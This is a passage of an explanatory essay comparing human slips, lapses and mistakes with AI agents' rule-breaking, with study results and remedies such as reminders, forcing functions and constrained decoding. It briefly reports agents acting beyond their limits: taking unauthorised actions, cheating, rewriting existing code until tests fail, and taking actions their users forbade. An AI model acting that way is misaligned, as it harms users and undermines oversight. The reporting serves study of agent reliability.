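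In an earlier experiment on six other jobs, agents without the rules took unauthorised actions in 55 per cent of runs where such an action was available, and in none where it wasn't. Agents that still had all the rules did so in 9 per cent of runs. Preserving a rule therefore removes the lapse, but some slips, mistakes or reasoned departures may remain.

### Telling load, distance and deletion apart

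A reminder can help whatever the cause, so an investigator learns more by changing the history, the amount of work and the rule separately. The counts below are invented and show how often three agents, each with a different problem, write a wrong date in 30 runs.

| Version of the failing step | Distant rule | Heavy load | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| Unrelated history removed | 5 | 20 | 29 |
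| Other tasks in the same request removed | 20 | 6 | 29 |
| Rule restated just before the invoice | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Rule absent | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Restating the rule helps all three agents, but removing unrelated history helps only the agent with a distant rule, and removing other tasks helps only the overloaded one. For the agent that lost its rule, the original step gives the same result as a step with the rule absent. Real agents will often have more than one problem, and their counts will be less distinct.

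When removing history, the investigator should at first leave in the agent's own earlier errors. If the agent stops making errors only after the investigator corrects those earlier replies, it was probably copying itself. The investigator should also check that a length limit didn't cut the answer off. Mittal's tests capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and an answer cut off by such a cap will lack any required ending, even if the model would have written one.

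If an agent's first error came before the first compaction, compaction didn't cause it. Some of the agents in Salle's study began cheating before the first compaction, while all three rules against it were still in their context. Many of their summaries later lost those rules, but that can't explain why the cheating began.

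## Testing coding and office agents where sources of guidance conflict

Even when compaction has not removed a rule, an agent can break it for reasons other than habit. A coding agent reads existing code before adding to it, and an office agent reads earlier entries, letters and spreadsheets. Any of these may depart from the rule, and the agent may copy them. If the invoice agent's ledger were already full of month-first dates, another month-first date could come from the model's training or from the ledger.

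### Separating the default, the examples and the rule

Three experiments, run in sequence on the same task, can separate the influence of an agent's defaults, the examples it is given, and written rules. The investigator first removes the rule and the examples to observe the agent's default behavior. Next, the investigator restores the examples but makes them all show the opposite of the default, so that following the default and copying the examples produce different outputs. Last, the investigator adds a written rule that contradicts the examples.

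Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, used this design in 5,625 runs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the main experiments, each agent had to extend a small task and project tracking web application with a function that looks up one task and returns its details. The researchers picked six details of the code that could each be written in two ways, such as returning a task's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1", and hidden tests accepted both.

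For each detail, all four agents had the same default, and without examples they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The defaults were the most direct options, such as returning the ID as the database stores it. When all six existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

The odds of the default fell from 359:1 to 1:359, a drop of about 11.8 in log-odds. That figure is very rough because each condition had only one exception. Still, a default that looks almost certain in isolation can be easy to override, so its strength alone poorly predicts what an agent will do in a real project.

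In this part of the study, however, the prompt asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so an agent that copied the code was also obeying an instruction. Agents followed existing code much less often in a different experiment. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a project whose code consistently used the better of two practices but had no written standard. The agents used the better practice in only 33 per cent of their decisions. The two studies covered different coding choices, which may account for some of the difference.

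Zhu and colleagues also found cases where a default survived. They repeated the test in four open-source projects, including one written in Go, where they made the nearby functions wrap their results in an outer field called "data". GPT-6 Sol copied the wrapper in all 30 runs, while Sonnet returned a bare result, its default, in all 30. In a later test in the same project, a written rule got Sonnet to use the wrapper in all 15 runs, even though the nearby code now returned bare results too.

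The number of examples mattered less than where they were. When the three existing task functions used one form and three similar project functions used another, agents adding a task function nearly always followed the task functions. They used the alternative form in 96 per cent of runs when only the task functions had it, and in 4 per cent when only the project functions did. For one detail, Sonnet used the alternative form in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the function that lists tasks, but never when there were two examples in the other task functions. To test whether an agent is copying, it therefore makes sense to change the most similar file first.

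### A written rule against the code and the default

In the last stage, the researchers asked for an option that conflicted with both the agents' default and the existing code. They tested two details with two agents. The table shows how many of 15 runs produced working code in the requested form.

| Guidance in the prompt | Sonnet, ID as text | GPT-6 Sol, ID as text | Sonnet, wrapped result | GPT-6 Sol, wrapped result | Total of 60 |
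|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 |
| Code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the code example only added one more example that conflicted with those already in the project, while the rule specified which to follow. The rule worked equally well in the task description and in the agent's instruction file (60 of 60 each). In the open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs.

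However, the rule both named the requested form and stated that it took precedence over the existing code. The study did not test a plain instruction such as "Return IDs as text", so it can't show how much of the success depended on the stated priority.

Outside coding projects, models also tend to follow plain rules over examples. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for a result that would show which one the model had used. They varied the order of the descriptions and which version of the function each one described. Among answers that matched either description, models followed a rule in ordinary words over worked examples 78 per cent of the time, and a rule in mathematical notation over worked examples 93 per cent of the time. Models differed widely, however. When examples conflicted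 with a rule in ordinary words, GPT-5.4 nano followed the examples 56 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 3 per cent.

### Outdated instruction files

Xu and Wu (2026) tested plain rules in coding projects in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Teams often write an instruction file once and then change the code without updating the file. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with instruction files that were out of date in this way. In one, the instructions were to use Python's simple `print` command for status messages, but every existing module used the more elaborate `logging` system.

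Each project required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. There were 16 kinds of choice across the projects, and each kind also appeared with the file's and the code's conventions swapped, so a model's own preference could not consistently favour the file. The request described only the new feature, not the conventions. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran GPT-6 Sol.

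In half of the 320 runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
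| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Overall, 90.1 per cent of choices followed the outdated file when the sentence was absent, and 91.4 per cent followed the code when the sentence was present. Without the sentence, Codex CLI removed a median of 198 lines to make old modules match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code and every test passed.

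Mohammadi and colleagues had already found the same tendency. In all 39 runs, agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it, even when the standard required worse code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors. In a comparison of three conditions, agents chose the better practice in 100 per cent of decisions with a correct standard, 33 per cent with no standard and 0 per cent with an outdated one. A team that can't update its instruction file may therefore do better to delete the outdated lines.

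### Why following an outdated file is not a slip

These agents meant to follow the file, and they did. Claude Code usually noticed that the file and the code disagreed, and one of its replies described the existing modules as going against the file. If the team no longer wanted the old convention, the error was a mistake in the sense that the agent correctly carried out a wrong plan. Much of the responsibility lies with whoever didn't update the file.

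Someone who saw only the finished code, though, could easily mistake this for a capture error. When a new module uses `print` in a project full of `logging`, it looks as if the model fell back on the most common command in beginners' Python. Deleting the line from the instruction file and running the job again would show whether the agent still uses `print` out of habit.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how models rank their inputs, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as lower-ranking tool output. The one-sentence fix is consistent with this, but an agent that followed the file for another reason might also have obeyed the sentence. Zhu's experiment suggests another possible reason, because the rule succeeded far more often even though it and the code example both arrived in the task description and so had the same rank. A direct test of the ranking would put the rule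 in a document the agent has to open and the code in the user's message.

In these experiments, agents followed the written rules in roughly 90% or more of their choices, including in one experiment where the rules conflicted with both the default and the surrounding code. These results contradict any general claim that defaults usually win. The rules were short, the agent received them at the start, and each job involved only a few of them.

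### How often agents break rules that oppose a default

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave agents more rules to follow, with 25 to 35 in each of 60 coding jobs. To identify defaults, they ran nine models on jobs with the relevant rule withheld and recorded a default where at least five models behaved the same way. Where they lacked this evidence, they used labels from other sources, including earlier manual work.

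Across 12 models, compliance ranged from 72 to 86 per cent on all scored rules and from 66 to 79 per cent on rules that opposed a default. Every model did worse on the opposing rules, by 5.8 points on average. This average understates the difference because the figure for all rules includes the opposing ones, which made up about 52 per cent of the judgements. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the gap was about 12 points.

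Some of those 12 points would appear even if defaults never led models to break rules, because a model can satisfy a rule that matches its default while ignoring it. The more useful figure is the 21 to 34 per cent of cases in which models broke a rule that opposed their default. This is a rough upper limit on capture errors in these tasks, since models may have broken some rules because they misjudged the rules' scope or lost track of them. The scores are also uncertain. A language model helped to judge 87 per cent of the cases, and when the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62 per cent of it.

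An agent also has to read a rule before that rule can conflict with its other guidance. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents working unaided on open-source projects opened the project's policy file in only 3.5 per cent of 347 runs. When given the rules, agents added a disclosure or ran extra checks as told, but none reliably withdrew its work when a rule required it, even when shown the exact clause. The cause may be a habit of finishing the job, but it could equally be a conflict between the rule and the user's request for the work.

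Tests with memorised names provide clearer evidence of habit. Mohammadi and colleagues took a task based on Pydantic, a popular Python library, and renamed some of the library's functions and other elements. Models used the supplied name correctly for 30 per cent of the renamed items when there were five new names, and for 18 per cent when there were ten or more. In other cases they returned to the name they had learned, used both names in one file or invented a third. The share of items for which they mixed old and new names rose from 8 per cent with five new names to 39 per cent with nineteen.

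### The right value in the wrong country's format

Office agents sometimes find the correct value and write it in the wrong format. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office jobs in seven languages. Each job was written for a particular country rather than translated. They inspected 400 failed runs by hand and found that in 15 per cent, the agent had understood the instruction but used another country's conventions, such as the American date order in an Italian document. The share was 7 per cent in English and 21 per cent across the other languages, including 27 per cent in Chinese.

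In one Italian task, the agent had to write a reminder letter stating the balance a client still owed. It found the right amount but did not write it in the Italian number format, 1.250,50, so the letter failed the check.

This looks very much like a capture error, but the published examples contain no instruction about number formats. The agent has to infer the format from the language of the job and the files it reads, such as a French mileage table that gives the rate as 0,38 euros per kilometre. The default has therefore overridden the examples in its files, not an explicit instruction. An investigator could add the line "Write amounts with a decimal comma" and rerun the failed jobs to see which errors persist. Errors that disappeared would show only that the agent had needed an explicit instruction.

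The percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often agents make this error. The comparison between 7 and 21 per cent is approximate because the jobs differ between languages. The English figure probably also understates the habit, since a model that always writes American dates makes no visible error in an American office.

The largest group of failures, 25 per cent, is called "distractor capture", but it is a different kind of error, which Norman would probably have called a description error. The agent also edits a file with a similar name to the intended one, such as the 2023 budget as well as the 2024 one.

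### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents also get stuck repeating a command after it has failed. An experiment on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, suggests that copying plays a large part in this, so the repetition may not be just a habit.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gave each model a task in a simulated office and chose a fixed incorrect tool call for it, such as one with a misspelled tool name. The study measured the probability the model assigned to that call before it had been tried, and again after the failed attempt appeared in the record. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the incorrect one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

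A third measurement separates copying from the effect of the error message. In this version, the record contains the same call followed by a neutral reply that says nothing about success or failure. If p is the probability of the wrong call, then

ln p(after failure) − ln p(before) = [ln p(after neutral reply) − ln p(before)] + [ln p(after failure) − ln p(after neutral reply)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the second is the effect of the error message reporting that the call failed. The total rise averaged 17.4, of which the text alone accounted for 14.5, or 83 per cent. The error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because it mentioned the tool again. In a separate test on program repair, real Python error messages lowered the probability slightly, but far too little to offset the copying.

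An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the rise.

When one of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own actions, 31 per cent of its failed calls were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deleting each failure from the record, so that the model couldn't copy it, raised the figure to 80 per cent. This is close to the maximum for a run of six steps, since the first failure can't be a repeat. The figure rose because the model always chose its most probable output, so it made the same call when it saw the same context again.

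A record of failure made repetition more likely in the controlled test and less likely in the free runs because the wrong call came from a different source in each. In the controlled test, Gumaan supplied a call that the model would hardly ever have written, so copying was almost the only reason to write it. In the free runs, the call was already the model's first choice, and the record at least gave the model something new to respond to. An agent can therefore repeat a call by copying it or by choosing it again from the same starting point, and deleting the text prevents only the copying. Software that blocked the exact call cut repeats to 8 per cent.

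In each family, the larger models were less prone to copy. Gumaan warns against extending the results to models many times larger, and the experiment provides little evidence about the leading agents of 2026.

### Telling habit from copying in the invoice log

Either cause could explain the wrong date in the invented invoice example. The agent's earlier entries were all day-first, so copying them would have given the right date. But the Chicago invoice read "March 4, 2026", and the agent may have copied that order. The earlier test changed the supplier's address, the currency and the date together, so it can't show whether the agent was following a habit triggered by American suppliers or copying the printed date.

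Two more versions of the task, each run 30 times with the date rule in place, would show whether the agent's errors come from a habit triggered by the American setting or from copying the date order on the page. One keeps the Chicago address and the dollars but prints the date as "4 March 2026". The other has a Leeds address and pounds but prints "March 4, 2026". If the agent gets the date wrong in 20 runs of the Chicago version and 2 of the Leeds version, the setting is triggering a habit. If those counts are reversed, the agent is copying the printed order.

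The agent may also have copied the error at step 60 from its own wrong entry at step 59, so the investigator should correct that entry before rerunning step 60.

### When weaker models ignore a precedence rule

Ranking the sources in a single sentence worked well for the coding agents tested by Zhu and by Xu and Wu, but it works less reliably on weaker models. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studied conflicts between an agent's memory (its stored notes about a user) and a skill document (a standard procedure). In one case, the memory recorded that the user had always deployed software to an old server, while the skill document required a new one.

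Pandey tested three open models on 52 such conflicts, for a total of 1,383 runs. In one condition, the prompt opened with a directive that skill documents take absolute precedence over memory. The table shows how often each model followed the skill document with and without the directive.

| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
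| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

The drops for the smallest model could be chance, but it clearly didn't follow the directive on facts and procedures, going against it about 60 per cent of the time. Moving the skill document closer to the user's request had more effect than the directive, raising the two figures to 69 and 76 per cent. These failures are conflicts of instructions rather than capture errors, because neither the memory nor the skill document was the model's default. They still show that an investigator should test a precedence rule on the particular model before relying on it.

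The agents seldom revealed which source they had followed. When they called a tool, they wrote no accompanying text 98.8 per cent of the time, so nobody reading the conversation would have learned that the sources conflicted.

A precedence rule can also lead an agent to take actions the user has forbidden. In the permission conflicts, the user's memory forbade an action, such as changing a database without approval, and the skill document required it. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28 per cent of these runs without the directive and in 90 per cent with it. The directive did not mention safety or permissions, and a developer might well have added it just to settle disagreements about formats and server addresses.

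## What prevents each kind of error in people

The directive that made GPT-OSS-20B follow its skill documents also made it take many more forbidden actions. Remedies for human error can likewise reduce one kind of error while increasing another, so it matters which kind a remedy acts on.

Norman matched remedies to slips in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, designers should address capture errors with command sequences that don't overlap, mode errors with better feedback about the state of the system, description errors with a better layout, and lost intentions with reminders. Norman added that people will make errors anyway, so designers should make systems insensitive to them. He based these rules on an analysis of slips, not on experiments comparing remedies.

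The rules all change the situation instead of the person. Railway records give some support for this approach. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* cites British studies in which a fairly small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the times trains passed a red light. If error-prone drivers were the main problem, these cases should have been spread across all the signals those drivers passed.

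### Forgotten final steps

Much of the experimental evidence concerns postcompletion errors, in which people achieve the main goal of a task and then leave out the last step. For example, they take their copies but leave the original in the photocopier, or take a snack from a vending machine but leave the change. Some psychologists class these errors as slips, as Norman would, but in Reason's terms they are lapses.

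Expertise doesn't prevent such omissions. The NASA researcher Dismukes describes flights on which pilots forgot a crucial step they had carried out on thousands of earlier flights. Dismukes attributes these lapses to the demands of handling several tasks at once and to failures of prospective memory, which means remembering to do something that has to wait until circumstances allow it.

*A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) argues that the extra step is easy to forget because it comes after the main goal has been met. In the experiment, people played a computer game in which they switched on a tracking device, destroyed an enemy ship and then had to switch the tracker off. Some players also had to remember letters as they played.

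*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports the results in its review of this research. Players with good working memory and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for players with poor working memory who also had to remember letters.

Li and colleagues then tested interruptions. They had 31 students fill orders on a simulated doughnut machine, which the students had to clean after each order. On some orders, the screen switched to an arithmetic task for 75 seconds. The table shows how often the students made three kinds of error.

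| Error | Straight after an interruption | Later in an interrupted order | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to clean the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Doing the stages in the wrong order | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Forgetting to select a compartment before using it | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the first two rows differ because each step reminds people of the next. An interruption just before cleaning breaks that link, but after an earlier interruption, later steps can restore it. Interruptions had no significant effect on forgetting to select a compartment, perhaps because the machine imposes that step and it isn't a natural part of making doughnuts. Protecting people from interruptions would therefore prevent only some kinds of omission.

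Two other students did not clean the machine on any order. The researchers excluded them because the students had probably misunderstood the task, which would make their omissions mistakes. A reminder of an intention would do little to help someone who never formed it.

In a second experiment, the machine needed cleaning on only a third of the orders, and students learned which ones from a notice at the start of the order. They forgot to clean it on 27 per cent of those orders, compared with 16 per cent in the first experiment, although interruptions just before cleaning were about equally common in both. The students had less practice at cleaning and had to remember the instruction throughout the order, and either could explain the increase.

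### Reminders at the moment of action

Whether a reminder works can depend on its timing. In a version of the tracker game described by Li and colleagues, Chung and Byrne (2008) gave some players a visual cue just before they had to switch the tracker off, and this cue eliminated the error. A static cue that appeared earlier in the task had no reliable effect.

An older experiment on a different error gave a similar result. Li (2005) describes a study in which people bought and sold shares using several windows and sometimes typed into the wrong one. Feedback that changed as they worked reduced these errors more than static feedback. The suggested reason was that people quickly got used to the static feedback and stopped responding to it.

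People dislike frequent cues, so Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008) built a system that tracks a person's eye movements and gives a cue only when those movements suggest that the person is about to forget the final step.

A cue at the right moment should also help prevent capture errors, because it strengthens the intention just when the habit is competing with it. Chung and Byrne's cue was completely successful, but their players had only forgotten a step and had no strong rival action to overcome. A reminder would probably be less effective against a habit.

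### Forcing functions and distinct situations

A forcing function makes the wrong action impossible or blocks progress until the person has done the right one. Calvin University's *Safety* gives the example of a cash machine that makes customers remove their card before it gives them money. A customer who forgets the card gets no cash, so the mistake is hard to overlook.

Byrne and Davis (2006) tested this kind of change on the tracker game, in another experiment that Li and colleagues review. They redesigned the task so that players had to switch the tracker off before they could finish. The redesign eliminated the error, whereas praise, reports of poor performance and retraining worked no better than practice alone.

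A forcing function can stop a wrong action whether it comes from a slip, a lapse or a mistake, but only if the designer foresees that action. If the designer has misunderstood the job, the forcing function will also impose the wrong procedure on people who know better.

When designers can't block a wrong action, they can make it harder to confuse with the right one. Capture errors can happen only when two sequences of actions start the same way, so Calvin University advises against common sequences that start alike. Excel's array formulas break this rule because the user types them like any other formula but has to finish with Ctrl-Shift-Enter instead of Enter. A different beginning would remind the user of the different ending before they pressed Enter out of habit.

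The advice for preventing description errors is to make different things look different and to keep dangerous commands away from common ones. Microsoft's Outlook 2003 put "Remove", which permanently deleted an email attachment, in the same menu as "Open" and "Save As". A difference also has to appear where people are looking. The Caps Lock light shows which mode the keyboard is in, but people seldom look at it while typing.

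These are sensible deductions from how slips happen, with much less experimental support than the redesigned tracker game.

### Why urging care does little against habits

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence from animal learning, neuroscience and other fields that the setting, the time of day or the previous action can trigger a habit directly, without activating any goal. Urging people to be careful relies on them acting on their goals if they care enough, but a stronger goal doesn't remove the trigger.

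Intentions predict behaviour, but much less well where habits are strong. *Breaking Habits With Implementation Intentions* (Adriaanse, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2011) reports a meta-analysis in which intentions had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations on behaviour when circumstances did not favour habits, and 0.22 when they did. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the intention would outscore about 77 per cent of people without it in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. The studies covered different behaviours, though, so habit may not account for the whole difference.

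Strong motivation can sometimes overcome a habit. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, showed students coloured lights for 400 milliseconds each and asked them to press a key for one colour and hold back for another. Students made more errors when green meant stop and red meant go than when the colours had their usual meanings. Swapping the meanings of blue and purple had no such effect.

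Feedback on their performance didn't help students when the colours reversed, but feedback combined with a cash incentive did. Motivation can therefore help, but these students knew that the rule had changed and had to concentrate only for a short task. Norman and Shallice's account predicts that the benefit would last only as long as their attention did, and someone entering invoices all day can't concentrate that long.

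Norman argues that blaming the person after an error also stops an organisation from learning and leaves the error-prone situation in place for the next operator. He discusses an operator on the Soviet Phobos space mission who was barred from later operations after an error in the code, even though he had tracked it down himself, while nobody mentioned the designers of the language or the software.

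### Practice and training

Practice can prevent errors or cause them, because it strengthens whatever people practise. Someone who drives home every day gets better at driving home, but also becomes more likely to miss the turn to the fish store when they mean to stop there. James Reason therefore describes absent-mindedness as the penalty for being skilled. Practising the turn would help, but exceptions like this are rare, so people get little practice at them.

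The experiments only partly fit this. In the tracker game, people forgot final steps less often over successive sessions in every condition, so practice did help people who were new to the task. In the share-trading study, the rate of typing into the wrong window did not change with experience. Dismukes's pilots had far more practice than either group and still left out steps. Practice may therefore remove beginners' errors but not the slips and lapses that remain in skilled work.

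Training works much better for mistakes than for slips. Reason's junior doctor didn't know the rule about kidney disease and could be taught it, but the same lesson wouldn't help a doctor who knows the right dose and writes the wrong one. Persuasion is more likely to help with violations, because the person chose to depart from the rule and could choose differently.

### A pause where the routines divide

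People can prepare a habitual response sooner than an intended one. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) trained people for four days to give set responses to visual cues. They then swapped the correct responses for two of the four cues and let people learn the new arrangement. People could follow it when they had time, but when the researchers controlled how long they had to prepare, the old responses reappeared, most often between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the cue. With longer preparation, the intended response replaced the habitual one.

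A short delay can prevent a capture error if it comes before the familiar and intended routines divide. Norman's driver, who meant to buy fish but drove straight home, would need to pause before the junction where the two routes split.

According to Calvin University's notes, a fixed amount of extra time can double the odds of being correct in a skilled decision. Suppose that amount is a tenth of a second, and someone is right 90 per cent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. An extra tenth of a second would raise the odds to 18 to 1, or 95 per cent, and another tenth would raise them to 36 to 1, or 97 per cent, with each further delay preventing fewer errors than the one before.

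Longer pauses can be counterproductive. In research on number entry cited in the same notes, briefly locking the screen encouraged people to check what they had typed, but a longer lock encouraged them to switch to another task. A pause meant to prevent slips would then become an interruption, which could cause a lapse.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan names a situation and the action to take in it, such as "If I am watching television and I want a snack, then I will take an apple." Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. People use them to attach the new action to the cue that used to trigger the habit, so they don't have to remember a general resolution at the right time.

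Adriaanse and colleagues tested whether a plan changes what the cue brings to mind. In their first experiment, 61 women named their usual snack at home and usual drink in a bar, along with an alternative to each. Each woman then made a plan to replace one of the two habits. Later, the word "home" or "bar" flashed for 50 milliseconds, and the women had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word.

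Without a plan, the women recognised the name of the habitual item faster than that of the alternative. With a plan, they recognised neither name faster than the other. Adriaanse and colleagues conclude that a plan makes people freer to choose, but that they will depart from the habit only if they strongly want to.

If-then plans also help least against strong habits, where people need them most. Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009), in *Planning to break unwanted habits*, found that these plans reduced smoking among people with weak or moderate smoking habits but not among those with strong ones. A laboratory experiment in the same paper showed a weaker version of this pattern with newly trained habits. The log-odds model would predict this, because a fixed shift in log-odds barely changes the probability of a default that is already almost certain.

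*Planning what not to eat* (Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues, 2011) found that plans which only rule out a habit, such as "If I am sad, then I will not eat chocolate," can strengthen the link between the situation and the habit. A plan should therefore name the action that will replace the habit.

A good plan can still cause trouble when circumstances change. In a game described in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* (van Timmeren and de Wit, 2022), players collected ice creams from passing vans, and only some flavours earned points. Some plans named the van ("If I see this van, then I will press") and others named the ice cream. The van plans helped people learn the game, but people who used them did worse in a later test, after some ice creams had changed in value.

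They did worse even on vans whose ice creams had kept their value. Van Timmeren and de Wit think these players had learned less about which van carried which ice cream, and advise caution with if-then plans for people who don't yet understand how a task works.

### Checklists and second checks

A checklist moves a list of steps from memory to paper, so it mainly helps prevent lapses. It can also catch a slip if one of its items requires comparing the result with the intention. It doesn't prevent mistakes that its author wrote into it.

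The best-known evidence comes from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals around the world that adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Among nearly 8,000 patients, the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent and the death rate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. The study compared patients before and after the change, with no control hospitals, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed.

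In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger before-and-after study of more than 200,000 procedures at 101 Ontario hospitals and found no significant benefit. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Given these figures, a modest reduction in deaths is possible, but a halving is very unlikely.

The Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths and complications to prevent, and they adopted the checklist under a provincial reporting requirement. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt, since saying "yes" to each item can itself become a habit.

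A second check can catch fewer errors when the checker hears the expected answer first. Suppose a nurse prepares 1,000 doses and gets 20 wrong. A colleague who works out every dose from scratch and misses one error in ten would let 2 wrong doses through. If the colleague first hears the answer the nurse expects, and so misses six errors in ten, 12 would get through, even though the check adds the same amount of work.

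Research in hospitals suggests that the weaker kind of check is common. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital, and hardly any of the double checks were independent. Where double-checking was mandatory, they found no significant association between it and fewer errors. A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers prevent more medication errors than one.

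### Actions that people can undo

Some errors will happen despite every other remedy, so Norman's last rule is to limit their consequences. Calvin University's notes recommend an undo command over an "Are you sure?" box. People who often delete files will soon click "yes" out of habit, so the box will no longer make them stop and check.

People can undo an error only after they notice it, so undo works better for slips, which they often notice, than for mistakes, which they may not discover until it is too late.

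### Predictions for language models

Several of these remedies address human limits that models don't share. A model doesn't tire during an afternoon of invoices or grow bored with a reminder. A silent pause gives it no extra computation, so a delay could help only if the model used it to write out or check something. A second copy of the same model has the same defaults, so it may approve the same wrong date.

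The predictions below extrapolate from the human evidence. "Large" means preventing more than half of the errors, "moderate" between a quarter and a half, and "small" less than a quarter. Where no experiment measured a remedy's effect on the error, the size is a guess based on the mechanism.

| Remedy | Error it should reduce | Expected effect | Feature of human cognition behind it | Should it transfer to models? |
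|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Any error that leads to the blocked action | Large, close to complete | None | Yes |
| Making similar situations look different | Capture and description errors | Moderate | Similar cues trigger the same routine | Yes |
| Cue at the moment of action | Lapses and capture errors | Large for lapses, moderate for capture errors | Intentions weaken while they wait | Yes |
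| Constant reminder | Lapses | Small | People stop noticing what never changes | May not: the small effect rests on habituation |
| Pause before the routines divide | Capture errors | Moderate | The habitual response is ready first | May not: only if the model does extra work during the pause |
| If-then plan that names the right action | Capture errors and lapses | Moderate for weak defaults, small for strong ones | A plan ties a cue to a new response | Uncertain |
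| If-then plan that only forbids the habit | Capture errors | None, or more errors | Naming the habit strengthens its link to the cue | Uncertain |
| Checklist | Lapses | Small to moderate | Memory is limited, and teams fail to share information | In part: a model may also tick items without checking them |
| Independent check | All kinds | Moderate if truly independent, otherwise small | Two people seldom lose attention at the same moment | May not, if the checker has the same defaults |
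| Urging care | Violations | Small for capture errors | Effort fades, and habits start without a goal | May not: the fading rests on fatigue and distraction |
| Teaching or clarifying the rule | Mistakes | Large for mistakes, small for capture errors | The person lacks the rule or misunderstands it | Yes |
| More practice at the usual task | Beginners' errors | None for capture errors, or more of them | Repetition strengthens habits | Uncertain: further training could also change the default itself |
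| Reversible actions | None, but they limit the harm | Large reduction in harm if someone notices in time | People can compare a slip with their intention | In part: undo works, but the model may not notice the error |

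## Choosing and testing countermeasures for agents

Some remedies for agents have no human counterpart. For example, a developer can make it impossible for a model to write a particular word. But the diagnosis still determines which remedy to try first.

| Diagnosis | Try first | If errors continue |
|---|---|---|
| Capture error | Block the default output, or let ordinary code write that part | Check the finished output automatically |
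| Lapse | Put the rule back after every compaction | Restate it just before the action it governs |
| Reasoned departure | Change the circumstance the model cited, or state that the rule still applies | Remove the agent's permission to take the action |
| Conflict of instructions | Delete or correct one of the instructions | Add a written priority rule and test it on that model |

If the agent has misunderstood the rule, clearer wording comes first.

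### Capture errors: blocking the default

In constrained decoding, software compares each possible next token with a grammar or a list of banned words before the model writes it. Tokens that would break the constraint get a probability of zero, and the software rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Z if the constraint allows x, and 0 otherwise,

where p(x) is the model's own probability for token x and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the right token has a probability of 0.6 and the constraint rules out tokens worth 0.2, Z is 0.8 and the right token rises to 0.75.

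Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that constrained decoding can't lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows that answer. Each step divides the answer's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never greater than 1.

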